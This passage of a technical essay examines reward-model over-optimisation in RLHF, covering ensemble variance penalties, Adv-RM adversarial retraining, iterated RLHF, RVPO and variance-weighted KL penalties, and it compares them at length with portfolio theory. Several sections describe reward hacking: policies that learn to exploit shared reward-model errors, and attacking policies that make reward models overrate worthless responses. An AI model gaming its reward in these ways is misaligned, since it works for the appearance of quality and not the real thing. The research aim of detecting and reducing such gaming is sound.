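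This check can catch an error that every reward model shares, but only if the error occurs in unfamiliar text. It would probably miss the list-formatted answers, because the preference data included some lists and each token in a list is common enough to pass. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that the reward model is accurate within the range of its data. The method also prevents the policy from using good responses that the data do not cover.

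### Training on adversarial examples

Bukharin and colleagues use disagreement to repair the reward model instead of penalising the policy. Their method, Adv-RM, works as follows:

1. Train an attacking policy by reinforcement learning. If the target reward model scores its response above the average for ordinary responses to that prompt, the attacker's reward is the target's score minus a multiple of a second reward model's score. Otherwise its reward is lower.
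2. Keep the responses that beat the average and on which disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its usual level.
3. Pair each of them with an ordinary response of above-average score, and label the ordinary response as preferred.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the human data, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack again.

In the simulation, the attacker succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Success meant producing a response that the target scored above average but whose gold score was at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. A policy trained for three times the best number of steps did so on only 1.3% of prompts. After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked, and policies could train against the repaired reward model for about three times as many steps before over-optimisation appeared.

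The attack also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to responses without punctuation and to responses with random text in the middle. Adv-RM uses the second reward model only to find such examples, so scoring responses during policy training takes no extra computation.

The method still relies on disagreement, so an attacker rewarded for the difference between two scores has no incentive to produce a response that both models overrate. Using a second model from a different developer should reduce the number of shared errors, but the method cannot detect the rest. Nobody checks the new labels, so if the target was right and the second model was wrong, the method trains the target to make a new mistake.

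*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from combining several kinds of adversarial training. Policies with 3 and 8 billion parameters moved less per token from the reference policy when trained against the more robust reward models. A language-model judge also preferred the policies trained with the strongest version to those trained with an ordinary reward model.

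### Collecting new labels

The most direct remedy is to have people compare the responses the policy has learned to write. If five models score a worthless answer 5 and a sound one 4, they all predict that annotators will choose the worthless answer 73% of the time. More models of the same kind would make the same prediction. When annotators choose the sound answer instead, their choices are evidence of the shared error, and training the reward models on those choices reduces it.

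In each round of iterated RLHF, people compare responses from the current policy, and developers train a new reward model and then train the policy again. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four rounds in a simulation much like that of Coste and colleagues. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels, the policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, followed by 6,000 steps of PPO with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated nearly every experiment with eight random seeds.

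The gap between the learned and gold scores narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its start. By the fourth, it stayed positive at such distances when each round restarted from the original policy, however the data were combined. Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. In every round, the distributions of learned and gold scores began to diverge again once the policy had moved far enough, so each new reward model was also reliable only within a limited distance.

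Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of using the earlier rounds, and training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Averaging the scores of the models from every round was no better than using the latest model alone when the reward models were small, but with larger ones, averaging and the worst-case rule improved considerably and came close to pooling the data. For a developer who already has the old comparisons, pooling is simpler, because only one reward model has to run during policy training.

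The policy's starting point in each round also mattered, and returning to the original policy was the most reliable option. A policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, even with a better reward model, partly because its responses had become less varied. Returning to the original policy limits how far the policy can improve in one round, but it also removes the effects of earlier over-optimisation.

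To find shared errors, a developer should label some responses that all the reward models score highly, especially kinds that have become more common during training. Labelling only the responses on which the models disagree would miss the same errors that the variance penalty misses.

New labels cannot correct an error that the annotators themselves make, a problem that simulations with a gold model leave out. Human annotators may choose a persuasive but wrong answer in every round, and each new reward model will then learn to score it above the alternatives with more confidence.

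## Is disagreement between reward models the same thing as financial risk?

Markowitz's rule subtracts the variance of a future return, while the ensemble rule subtracts the variance of several estimates of one response's reward, whose true value is a single fixed number. The formulas look alike because variance can measure either kind of spread, but the reason for penalising it depends on which kind it is.

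### Four kinds of variance

| What varies | Example | Does more data reduce it? | Possible reason to penalise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A future outcome | A share's return next year | No | The investor must bear the losses |
| Beliefs about a fixed quantity | The true reward of a response | Yes | Optimisation may exploit mistaken beliefs |
| People's tastes | How much different users like a response | No | Fairness to those who like it least |
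| Performance on several objectives | A response's accuracy, safety and format | No | One serious failure can spoil a response |

More preference data would usually make reward models agree more, but it would not make shares less volatile, give users the same tastes or make an unsafe response safe.

An ordinary ensemble does not measure differences in taste among annotators. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer formal answers and 30% always prefer casual ones. A reward model trained on their pooled choices learns to score the formal answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points. With enough data, every member learns the same gap, so the models agree almost perfectly even though the annotators disagree.

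To penalise differences in taste, a developer would need a separate reward model for each group of people and take the variance across groups. The policy would then favour responses that everyone finds acceptable over responses that some people love and others dislike. Whether that is desirable is a question of fairness, and better estimates of each group's tastes would not settle it.

### Penalising uneven performance

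Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, penalise variance across objectives. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses and a judge scores them on several criteria. The method rescales the scores on each criterion to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the group, which gives a response the score Zⱼ on criterion j. An existing method, GDPO, averages these scores, so a response can make up for failing one criterion by doing well on the others. RVPO uses a soft minimum instead:

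score = −(1/k) · log( average of e^(−k·Zⱼ) ).

This is the formula that Hahami and colleagues derive from an imaginary adversary, with k in place of 1/β. Its value therefore lies between the mean and the lowest score. When the scores differ little, it is close to the mean minus k/2 times the variance.

Suppose one response scores 1 for accuracy, 1 for clarity, 1 for completeness and −3 for safety, while another scores 0 on all four. Both have a mean of 0, but at k = 1 the soft minimum gives the unsafe response −1.67 and the balanced one 0. The unsafe response's four scores can all be right because they describe different features. If an ensemble produced the same four numbers, they would be conflicting estimates of one quantity, so at most one of the two values, 1 or −3, could be right.

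Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 20,000 medical prompts, each with 5 to 17 criteria. A small language model judged whether each response met each criterion. They then tested the policies on the 5,000 questions of HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The table gives the average score over five training runs, first at the best checkpoint of each run and then at the end of training:

| Model size | Mean (GDPO) | Mean minus variance | Soft minimum (RVPO) | Lowest score |
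|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.178, then 0.111 | 0.172, then 0.023 | 0.180, then 0.154 | 0.180, then 0.136 |
| 7 billion | 0.192, then 0.022 | 0.215, then 0.160 | 0.214, then 0.152 | 0.190, then 0.041 |
| 14 billion | 0.207, then 0.042 | 0.222, then 0.153 | 0.254, then 0.217 | 0.243, then 0.157 |

The soft minimum beat the mean at every model size, mostly because its score fell less late in training. Subtracting the variance itself worked well for the two larger models, but for the smallest it ended with a much lower score than the mean did. One possible reason is that the variance penalty grows without limit, while the soft minimum never falls below the lowest score.

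Some of RVPO's advantage may come from tuning. Montero and colleagues chose the strength of the penalties from HealthBench results for the 7-billion-parameter model, then kept the same settings for the other sizes. In a single run at 7 billion parameters, they also made the comparison fairer to the mean by weighting the rescaled criteria by importance. The mean's final score rose from 0.026 to 0.213, compared with 0.204 for RVPO. On a second task, calling software tools with one reward for correctness and one for format, RVPO learned the format faster but ended with about the same accuracy as the mean.

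A low score on a criterion can also come from an unreliable judge. Montero and colleagues tested this by replacing one criterion's verdicts with random ones. That criterion's influence on the total rose to 1.19 times an equal share under RVPO and to 2.10 times under the lowest-score rule. Neither rule separates a real weakness from noise in the judging. The random verdicts had no detectable effect on the HealthBench score, but they were independent from one response to the next, so the policy had no consistent error to exploit.

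### Why risk aversion does not carry over

Variance in returns affects how much money an investor ends up with. Someone who puts $100,000 into shares may have $120,000 or $80,000 a year later, and a risk-averse investor accepts a lower expected return to narrow that range.

A financial return measures money, whereas the true reward, r*, is by definition the quality that the developer wants. A user who receives a response of uncertain quality does face a kind of gamble, but if a bad answer does more harm than a good answer does good, r* should already reflect this. Subtracting a variance as well would count the harm twice. A developer who measures value in reward and trusts the probabilities implied by the ensemble should therefore maximise the mean, and risk aversion gives no reason to penalise variance.

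Learned scores may measure value badly. In the Bradley-Terry model, a one-point gap reflects how often annotators prefer one answer to another, whatever the consequences. Suppose annotators reject a slightly wrong drug dose as often as they reject a clumsy sentence. Both mistakes then lower the score by the same amount, although only the wrong dose can injure someone. A developer could correct this by applying a concave utility function to the scores, which would be risk aversion in the ordinary sense. But the developer would need to know how harmful the mistakes are to choose that function, and disagreement between reward models does not provide that information.

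The coefficients also mean different things. An investor's γ describes a preference, so better estimates of returns would give no reason to change it. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning λ freely may partly make up for a badly calibrated variance. For example, if the reward models are so similar that their variance is a quarter of what it should be, a developer needs a λ four times as large for the same degree of caution.

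### Learning from outcomes

An investor who expected to gain 8% and loses 15% can see the loss, and can use each month's return on every asset to revise the estimates. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Ambiguous Financial Markets with Learning* (Bäuerle and MacKay, 2026) models an investor who learns in this way. The investor does not know the assets' drifts, or average rates of growth, but starts with a probability distribution over them and updates it as prices move.

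Suppose an investor's belief about the drift of a single share is normally distributed. Let v be the initial standard deviation of that belief divided by the share's volatility. After t years of watching the price, the variance of the belief has fallen by a factor of 1 + v²t. If the volatility is 20% a year and the initial uncertainty about the drift is 4 percentage points, v is 0.2. After 25 years the variance has halved, so the uncertainty has fallen to 2.8 points. Learning is slow, but the investor gets the evidence just by watching the price.

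Nobody observes the true reward of most responses. A gold model could score all 12.5 million responses in Coste and colleagues' best-of-n experiment, which is too many for human annotators. Iterated RLHF adds new comparisons, but each one takes an annotator's time.

The variance is harder to check for the same reason. An investor can check whether past returns fell within the range the covariance matrix implied, but a developer can make a similar check only on responses that people have judged, and the policy may since have started producing other kinds.

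### When investors optimise their own mistakes

The closest financial counterpart to reward over-optimisation is error in estimating expected returns. Markowitz's variance term does little to prevent this error, because it measures how much returns vary, not how wrong the estimates are.

The investment researcher Richard Michaud made this problem well known. His paper *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma* (1989) argues that the main fault of mean-variance optimisation is that it tends to maximise the effects of errors in its inputs, and that the result can be worse than weighting all assets equally. *Portfolio Optimization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Kellerer, 2019) explains why. The optimiser puts the most money into assets that appear to have high expected returns, low variances and low covariances, and assets are especially likely to appear this way when the investor has overestimated their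 returns or underestimated their variances.

Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal illustrate the effect with two identical assets in *1/N* (2006), a draft of their study of equal weighting. Each asset has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. If the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the optimiser puts 635% of the money into it and −535% into the second, meaning it sells the second short to buy more of the first.

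The investor now expects to earn 14.4%. The true expected return is still 8%, and the standard deviation has risen to about 26%. As with a reward model, selection has turned a small error into a large gap between the estimated and true results. Without short selling, the same error would put all the money into the first asset, which would do almost no harm because the assets are nearly interchangeable. Portfolio weights can therefore be badly wrong without causing a large loss.

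Mark Kritzman (2006) dismissed Michaud's phrase for the problem, "error maximization", as hype on the basis of two example portfolios, and Michaud (2019) replied. Tests on many sets of assets are better evidence than a few examples.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 14 portfolio models with the 1/N rule, which divides the money equally among N assets. According to the 2006 draft, they estimated expected returns and covariances from the previous 120 months, chose a portfolio, recorded its return in the following month, and then moved the whole window forward by one month. They measured performance mainly by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation. Three of the seven datasets gave these monthly ratios:

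| Assets | Optimised with hindsight | Optimised on past data | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the American stock market | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| International stock indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| American shares grouped by size and value, plus four factor portfolios | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The hindsight column uses the whole history of returns both to choose the portfolio and to judge it, so it shows what an investor could gain without estimation error. In practice, the error more than cancelled the gain. None of the 14 models consistently beat equal weights across the seven datasets, even though several correct for estimation error. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison and found that equal weights were still hard to beat.

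In some months of the international dataset, the optimised weight on a single index exceeded 100,000%. This is partly because the procedure divides the weights by their total, which can be close to zero. Minimising the variance alone gave much more moderate weights and usually better results.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data optimisation needs. If the investor knows the covariances but estimates the expected returns from M months of data, equal weights do better on average when

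S*² − S₁² < N/M,

where S* is the monthly Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and S₁ that of the equal-weight portfolio. The left side is the advantage of perfect optimisation, and the right side is the cost of estimating N expected returns. With 25 assets, S* = 0.20 and S₁ = 0.12, the investor needs about 980 months, or 81 years. For parameters typical of American shares, with the covariances also unknown, DeMiguel and colleagues put the requirement at more than 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50.

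### Separate penalties for risk and ignorance

An investor can include uncertainty about the expected return in the total variance. DeMiguel and colleagues note that, for normally distributed returns and no prior information, this multiplies the covariance matrix by 1 + 1/M, where M is the number of months of data. With 120 months, the increase is only 0.8%, which has almost no effect on the portfolio. For this uncertainty to change the portfolio much, the investor has to penalise it more heavily than ordinary risk.

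Maccheroni, Marinacci and Ruffino (2013), in *Alpha as ambiguity*, proposed a rule of this kind. In the form that Bäuerle and MacKay use, with slightly different symbols, the investor maximises

E[R] − (γ/2) · E[Var(R | μ)] − (θ/2) · Var(E[R | μ]).

R is the portfolio's return and μ is its unknown expected value. The first penalty applies to the variation that would remain if the investor knew μ. The second applies to uncertainty about μ, which economists call ambiguity. The two variances add up to the total variance, so setting θ equal to γ gives Markowitz's rule. An ambiguity-averse investor has a θ larger than γ.

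Suppose a familiar fund has an expected return of 6%, a new fund has 7%, and both would have a standard deviation of 20% if their expected returns were known exactly. The investor is sure of the familiar fund's expected return, but their estimate of the new fund's has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With γ = θ = 3, the familiar fund scores 0 and the new fund 0.6%, so an investor who must choose one picks the new fund. With θ = 10, the new fund scores −0.25%, so the investor picks the familiar one. The choice changes at θ = 8.

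Let R be the true reward of a response. If the developer knew r*, R would have no remaining variance, so the first penalty is zero. This leaves E[r*] − (θ/2)·Var(r*), which is the ensemble rule with λ = θ/2, provided that the spread of the models' scores reflects the real uncertainty. The ensemble's variance penalty therefore matches the ambiguity penalty, and the market-risk penalty has no counterpart in the ensemble rule.

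This gives the penalty a precedent in finance but does not show that a developer should use it. The economic case starts from experiments by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, in which most people preferred bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. Kellerer points out that this preference violates an axiom of the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. A developer has a more practical reason to treat ignorance separately: training steers the policy towards responses that the reward models score too highly.

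Garlappi, Uppal and Wang (2007), in *Portfolio Selection with Parameter and Model Uncertainty*, use a worst case instead of a second variance. They place a confidence interval around each estimated return, assume the least favourable values within the intervals, and choose the portfolio that does best under that assumption. This method resembles the use of lower confidence bounds for reward models.

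In the example of the two identical assets, ten years of data give each estimated return a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. Suppose the intervals extend one standard error either side of the estimates. The worst case is the bottom of the interval for an asset the investor holds and the top for one sold short. In the worst case, short-selling the second asset to buy the first would then mean earning 2.7% and paying 14.3%. The cautious investor therefore makes no short sales and, unless extremely averse to risk, puts everything into the first asset. The estimate is still wrong, but the loss it causes is now negligible.

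Garlappi and colleagues found that their portfolios were more stable and had higher Sharpe ratios than classical and Bayesian portfolios. Kellerer repeated their test on eight international stock indexes, then varied the settings and tried German shares. The method did better than ordinary optimisation and a Bayesian correction, but equal weights and the minimum-variance portfolio beat it in most tests. Kellerer concludes that errors in the expected returns outweigh the benefits of optimising the portfolio.

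### Equal weights and plain averaging

Equally weighted portfolios did well against optimised ones, and plain averaging has done about as well as penalised averaging in most tests with human preference data. In both cases the simpler rule avoids a quantity that is hard to estimate, though the quantity is different in each.

With 120 months of normally distributed returns, an expected annual return of 8% and an annual standard deviation of 20%, the standard error of the average return is 79% of the expected return. The relative error of the variance is only about 13%. It therefore makes sense for investors to ignore estimated returns and use only the variances and covariances, as the minimum-variance portfolio does. With only five reward models, the variance is poorly estimated, and plain averaging ignores it and uses only the mean. A developer who copied the minimum-variance portfolio would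 choose the response on which the models agreed most, even if they all gave it a low score.

Equal weighting also loses less with reward models than with assets. If the reward models are equally accurate and every pair has equally correlated errors, weighting each by 1/K gives the most accurate weighted average. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models of each size were almost equally accurate, so equal weights were a natural choice. Assets differ much more. In the three datasets above, the best portfolio in hindsight had a Sharpe ratio 1.6 to 3 times that of equal weights. Equal weights did better in practice only because investors could not identify that portfolio in advance.

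The similarity ends when the policy starts to optimise. The 1/N investor uses no estimates of return, so there are no estimation errors to exploit. A developer who averages reward models gives them equal weight, but still trains the policy to favour the responses with the highest average. The equivalent of the 1/N rule would be to ignore the reward models and sample from the reference policy. That would avoid over-optimisation but give up the large real improvement that Eisenstein and colleagues measured with plain averaging.

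## Can a policy spread its risk across responses as a portfolio does?

An investor can lower risk by dividing money among assets whose returns do not move together. A policy also divides a fixed total, because the probabilities of all the responses to a prompt add up to one. The usual penalty penalises each response for the reward models' disagreement about it, and ignores how the errors on different responses are related. If we treat the probabilities as portfolio weights, we can write a penalty much closer to Markowitz's. Whether this makes a better rule depends on who receives the average of the responses and on the nature of the reward models' errors.

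### Charging each response or the whole policy

Let aᵢ(y) = rᵢ(y) − m(y) be the amount by which reward model i scores response y above the ensemble mean. For a policy that writes y with probability π(y), the usual rule charges the average disagreement,

D = Σ_y π(y) · (1/K) Σᵢ aᵢ(y)².

Markowitz's rule would charge the variance of the whole policy's score. To compute it, we take the policy's average score under each reward model and then the variance of those K averages:

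V = (1/K) Σᵢ ( Σ_y π(y)·aᵢ(y) )².

D is linear in the probabilities, so without a KL penalty the best policy under D puts all its probability on the response with the highest m − λv, just as an investor who cares only about expected return buys a single security. V is quadratic in the probabilities, and expanding the square gives the sum of π(y)π(y′)C(y, y′) over all pairs of responses, where C(y, y′) is the average of aᵢ(y)·aᵢ(y′) over the models. This is Markowitz's portfolio variance, with C as the covariance matrix.

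V is never larger than D. For any one model, the average of aᵢ(y)² over the policy's responses, minus the square of the average of aᵢ(y), is the variance of aᵢ(y) over those responses, and a variance cannot be negative. Averaging over the models gives

D − V = (1/K) Σᵢ Var_π( aᵢ(y) ).

The gap is large when each model scores some responses above the ensemble mean and others below it, and zero when each model's deviation from that mean is the same for every response the policy writes.

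Suppose four models score two responses with the same mean, and their deviations from it are as follows:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second response | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Even mix of the two | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |

The errors on the two responses are uncorrelated, as independent errors would be on average. An even mix of the two has a penalty of 1 under D and 0.5 under V. An even mix of ten such responses would still have a penalty of 1 under D, but only 0.1 under V. If the errors on every pair of responses had a correlation of 0.8, the penalty for the mix of ten under V would be 0.82, so mixing would hardly help.

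### Who receives the average?

An investor who splits money evenly between two assets receives half the return of each, but a policy that is equally likely to give either of two responses still gives the user only one of them.

The difference is easy to quantify. Suppose we sample N responses to the same prompt and average their true rewards. If all the responses have the same mean score and the spread of the models reflects the real uncertainty, the variance of that average is

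V + (D − V)/N.

For a single response this equals D, so the usual penalty correctly measures the uncertainty one user faces. In the example, the variance is 1 for one response, 0.75 for two, 0.55 for ten, and close to 0.5 for thousands. Spreading risk across responses helps a developer who cares about average quality over many users with the same question.

Errors also average out across prompts. Suppose a policy answers 10,000 prompts and the error on each answer has a variance of 1. If the errors are independent, the average error has a variance of 0.0001. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01, the variance is about 0.0101, and nearly all of it comes from the correlation. A developer who wanted to limit uncertainty about average quality could therefore ignore errors confined to one prompt and penalise only those that recur across many, such as a reward model's tendency to overrate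 lists. The per-response penalty penalises both kinds equally.

Best-of-n sampling cannot spread risk across responses to the same prompt, because it generates n candidates but returns only one. All the weight falls on that response, so D equals V. Adding securities to a portfolio usually lowers its risk, but adding candidates makes the estimate worse because the selection rule has more errors to choose from. Afrin and Shihab prove that, for normally distributed errors, the winner's mean score exceeds its true reward by at most √(2s² log n) on average, apart from a constant offset for the prompt, where s² is the variance of the error in the mean score. With s² = 1, this limit rises from 2.4 points for 16 candidates to 2.9 for 64. The winner's true reward can fall short of the best candidate's by up to twice this limit on average.

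### Errors that spreading leaves in place

Averaging removes errors only if they are as often negative as positive, but the optimizer's curse makes the errors on the chosen responses positive on average. Spreading risk across many responses therefore makes the average overestimate more predictable without making it smaller. In the earlier example of three equally good options, the highest estimate was 0.85 too high on average. Over 10,000 such choices, the average overestimate will still be 0.85, give or take about 0.01.

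Penalising V can also reward a policy for combining several exploits. Suppose five responses are all worthless, but each scores 5 under a different one of five reward models and 0 under the other four. Each response has a mean of 1 and a disagreement of 4, so at λ = 0.5 the usual rule gives it −1. A policy that writes all five equally often has an average score of 1 under every model, so V is zero and its penalised score is 1. This is higher than the score of a sound response that all five models correctly score at 0.9.

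The same cancellation would remove risk for an investor. Someone who splits a dollar equally among five assets is certain to get the dollar back if exactly one of them will return five times its price and the others nothing. The mix of responses would be equally safe if exactly one of the five reward models were sure to be right. But all five may overrate the same response, and training moves the policy towards such responses.

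Such combinations are easy to find with a small ensemble. For each response, five models' deviations from their mean sum to zero, so a mix of responses has no measured risk if the weighted average deviation is zero for four of the models. With a hundred responses, there will usually be many such mixes. The usual penalty is cruder, but a policy can't avoid it by offsetting one model's error with another's.

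### Penalties on the whole policy in RLHF

Several methods penalise uncertainty for the policy as a whole, usually measured as a standard deviation. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. They average the features of the policy's responses over all prompts, subtract a reference vector because the scores have no fixed zero, and penalise the uncertainty of the score for the resulting vector.

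They also prove that pessimism can be necessary. In one problem with four possible responses, choosing the response with the highest learned score loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons the developer collects. The pessimistic rule's loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) sets out both a penalty on each response and a penalty on the policy as a whole.

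AdvPO, which searches for the single least favourable reward function, also belongs to this group. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is never more pessimistic than a separate penalty on each response, because the length of an average of vectors cannot exceed the average of their lengths. This is the standard-deviation version of the inequality between V and D. In the two-response example, AdvPO's penalty would be 0.71, compared with 1 for separate penalties.

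Some of AdvPO's gain comes from its penalty. Against a version of PPO that used the same reference responses but no uncertainty penalty, AdvPO won 35.5% of comparisons and lost 25% on dialogue, and won 55% and lost 39% on summaries. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare AdvPO to a per-response penalty when neither used reference responses, so their experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from applying the penalty to the policy as a whole.

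### A limit on change, weighted by variance

Two related papers compare the policy to a portfolio more directly: Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, and Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*. Both maximise the average learned score subject to

Σ σ²(y) · ( π(y) − π_ref(y) )² ≤ ε,

where σ²(y) is the variance of the score for response y, the sum runs over all prompts and responses, and ε limits the total change. The policy can shift a lot of probability between responses with reliable scores, but only a little towards or away from responses with unreliable ones. The constraint is quadratic, like Markowitz's variance, but it contains no covariances.

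The theory assumes that every learned score equals the true reward plus a normally distributed error with mean zero, independent across responses. Given this, both papers prove that weighting the constraint does not raise the policy's chance of ending up worse than the reference policy. The proof omits the requirement that probabilities sum to one, but the conclusion still holds with it, provided that no probability reaches zero. In a simulation with three responses, the chance of ending up worse fell from 39% to 0.15%.

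Assuming zero-mean errors excludes the errors that all the reward models share. It also mostly rules out over-optimisation, because in this model the change in true reward is proportional to the size of the step away from the reference policy. For any given set of scores, a longer step in the same direction either keeps improving the policy or keeps making it worse, until some probability reaches zero. The true reward cannot rise and then fall as it did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

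Measurements by the same three researchers contradict the assumption of independence. In their RewardBench results, the difference between two responses' scores varied far less than it would if the errors were independent. The constraint therefore overstates the risk of shifting probability from one response to the other, by a factor of about 3.6 on chat prompts and about 105 on reasoning prompts. A full covariance matrix would correct this, because any constant that a reward model adds to all its scores for a prompt cancels when one response gains the probability that another loses.

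### Is reward divided by variance a Sharpe ratio?

The Sharpe ratio divides by the standard deviation of returns, not the variance. Banerjee and Gopalan use the name for the score divided by its variance, and the 2025 paper calls that ratio analogous to the Sharpe ratio. Doubling all returns leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged but halves the ratio of return to variance. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) defines the Sharpe ratio with the standard deviation, then trains an investment policy to maximise it.

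In finance, return divided by variance helps determine how much of each asset to hold. Suppose two uncorrelated assets are both expected to earn 4% more than the risk-free rate, with standard deviations of 10% and 20%. Their Sharpe ratios are 0.4 and 0.2, and their ratios of return to variance are 4 and 1. The portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio holds the two assets in a four-to-one ratio. Its Sharpe ratio is 0.45, higher than either asset's.

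The published solution to the quadratic constraint follows the same pattern, changing each response's probability in proportion to R̂(y)/σ²(y), where R̂ is the learned score. The comparison with finance therefore works for the portfolio weights. But reward scores have no baseline equivalent to the risk-free rate, from which an investor measures returns. When the probabilities must sum to one, the formula has to replace R̂(y) with R̂(y) minus a weighted average of the scores for that prompt.

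### The variance-weighted KL penalty

For training, both papers replace the quadratic constraint with a variant of the KL penalty that fits into existing PPO software. The policy maximises the average of

R̂(y) − β·σ²(y)·log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ).

The published solution is π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·e^(R̂(y)/(βσ²(y))). The proofs reach it by dividing the expression by βσ²(y) inside the average. Since σ² differs between responses, this division changes their relative weight in the average instead of harmlessly rescaling the whole expression.

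The correct solution needs a multiplier ν for each prompt to make the probabilities sum to one. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

R̂(y) − βσ²(y)·[ log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + 1 ] − ν = 0,

and therefore

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( (R̂(y) − ν)/(βσ²(y)) − 1 ).

The published form would be right if σ² were the same for every response, because the terms with ν and −1 would then be a constant factor. When σ² varies, the term with ν varies too, because σ² divides ν as well as the score. Adding a constant to every score then raises ν by the same amount, so the correct solution stays the same, but the published one changes.

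PPO introduces a further difference because it treats the reward for each sampled response, including the KL term, as a fixed number. Training settles when R̂(y) − βσ²(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is the same for all responses. This gives the correct solution except that the −1 is missing, which makes no difference with an ordinary KL penalty.

Suppose the reference policy writes two responses equally often, both have the same score, their variances are 1 and 4, and β = 1. The more certain response then has these probabilities:

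| Score of both responses | Published formula | Exact optimum | Where PPO settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 74% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 74% | 50% |
| −2 | 18% | 74% | 50% |

The exact optimum always favours the more certain response, but the published formula can favour either, depending on where the reward scale's arbitrary zero is set. For small changes to the policy, the weighted KL penalty is approximately β times the increase in the policy's average variance, plus a term that penalises squared changes in probability. It therefore includes the usual variance penalty, with λ = β.

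PPO does not keep that part. It leaves two equally scored responses alone and only makes the policy slower to change the probability of an uncertain one. An uncertain response with a low score therefore loses less probability than an equally low-scoring response that is certain, much as in statistical shrinkage.

### More consistent results from run to run

The main experiments trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with ten reward models that shared one frozen network and differed only in their final layers. Those layers had 20,480 trainable parameters in total, so any error due to the shared network's features was common to all ten. A larger reward model, based on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, supplied the true reward. Both papers trained many policies with each method and compared their average true rewards:

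| Experiment | Policies per method | Ordinary PPO: mean (variance) | Variance-aware PPO: mean (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 40 | 0.34 (0.060) | 0.22 (0.012) |
| 2024, repeated | 100 | 0.43 (0.038) | 0.41 (0.016) |
| 2025 | 80 | 0.31 (0.076) | 0.34 (0.012) |

The 2024 method weighted the KL term by the standard deviation, and the 2025 method weighted it by the variance. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers chose KL coefficients of 0.2 for ordinary PPO and 0.05 for the variance-aware version, so that both trained policies ended up about equally far from the reference policy.

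In all three experiments, the variance-aware policies differed much less from one another than the ordinary PPO policies did, but their average reward was less stable. In the first experiment it was 0.12 lower than that of ordinary PPO, and with a standard error of about 0.04, that gap is too large to be chance. The means did not differ significantly in the repeat or in the 2025 experiment. The variance-aware mean also rose from 0.22 to 0.41 between the two 2024 experiments, far more than random variation between policies would explain, so some other condition probably changed.

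In 2025, 29% of the ordinary policies scored below the reference policy, compared with 5% of the variance-aware ones. Nearly all of the difference is due to the narrower spread of the variance-aware policies' scores. If both sets of rewards are normally distributed, the published means and variances give these two percentages when the reference score is about 0.16.

The reason the spread narrowed is less clear. The theory concerns a developer who trains an unlucky reward model. In the first 2024 experiment, Banerjee and Gopalan tested something close to this by training four policies on each of the ten reward models. In 2025, however, all 80 policies in each group learned from the average of the same ten models, so differences between those policies must come from randomness in PPO and in sampling responses.

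Banerjee and colleagues also ran six more comparisons, training Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B with each of three large language models as judges. Each judge gave a range of plausible scores for a text's aesthetic value. The training reward was a random number from that range, and the true reward was defined as the midpoint. The variance of the policies' true rewards fell by a factor of 2.5 to 9, again with no significant difference in the means. When the researchers narrowed the scale from 1–100 to 1–10 for one model and judge pair, the uncertainties became more alike and the factor fell from 4.5 to 1.8. This agrees with the theory that the weighting matters only if some scores are less certain than others. But the errors in these tests were unbiased and newly drawn each time, so the policy had no lasting error to exploit.

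None of these experiments shows that the method prevents over-optimisation. Neither paper tracks the true reward as training continues, and the GPT-2 policies trained with ordinary PPO still scored above the reference policy on average, so there was no average decline to prevent. The optimisation was also mild, as the policies in the 2024 experiments ended 1.2 to 1.4 nats from the reference policy, less than the 1.8 nats of best-of-16 sampling. More consistent results would still benefit a developer who can train only once, provided that the average reward is no lower.
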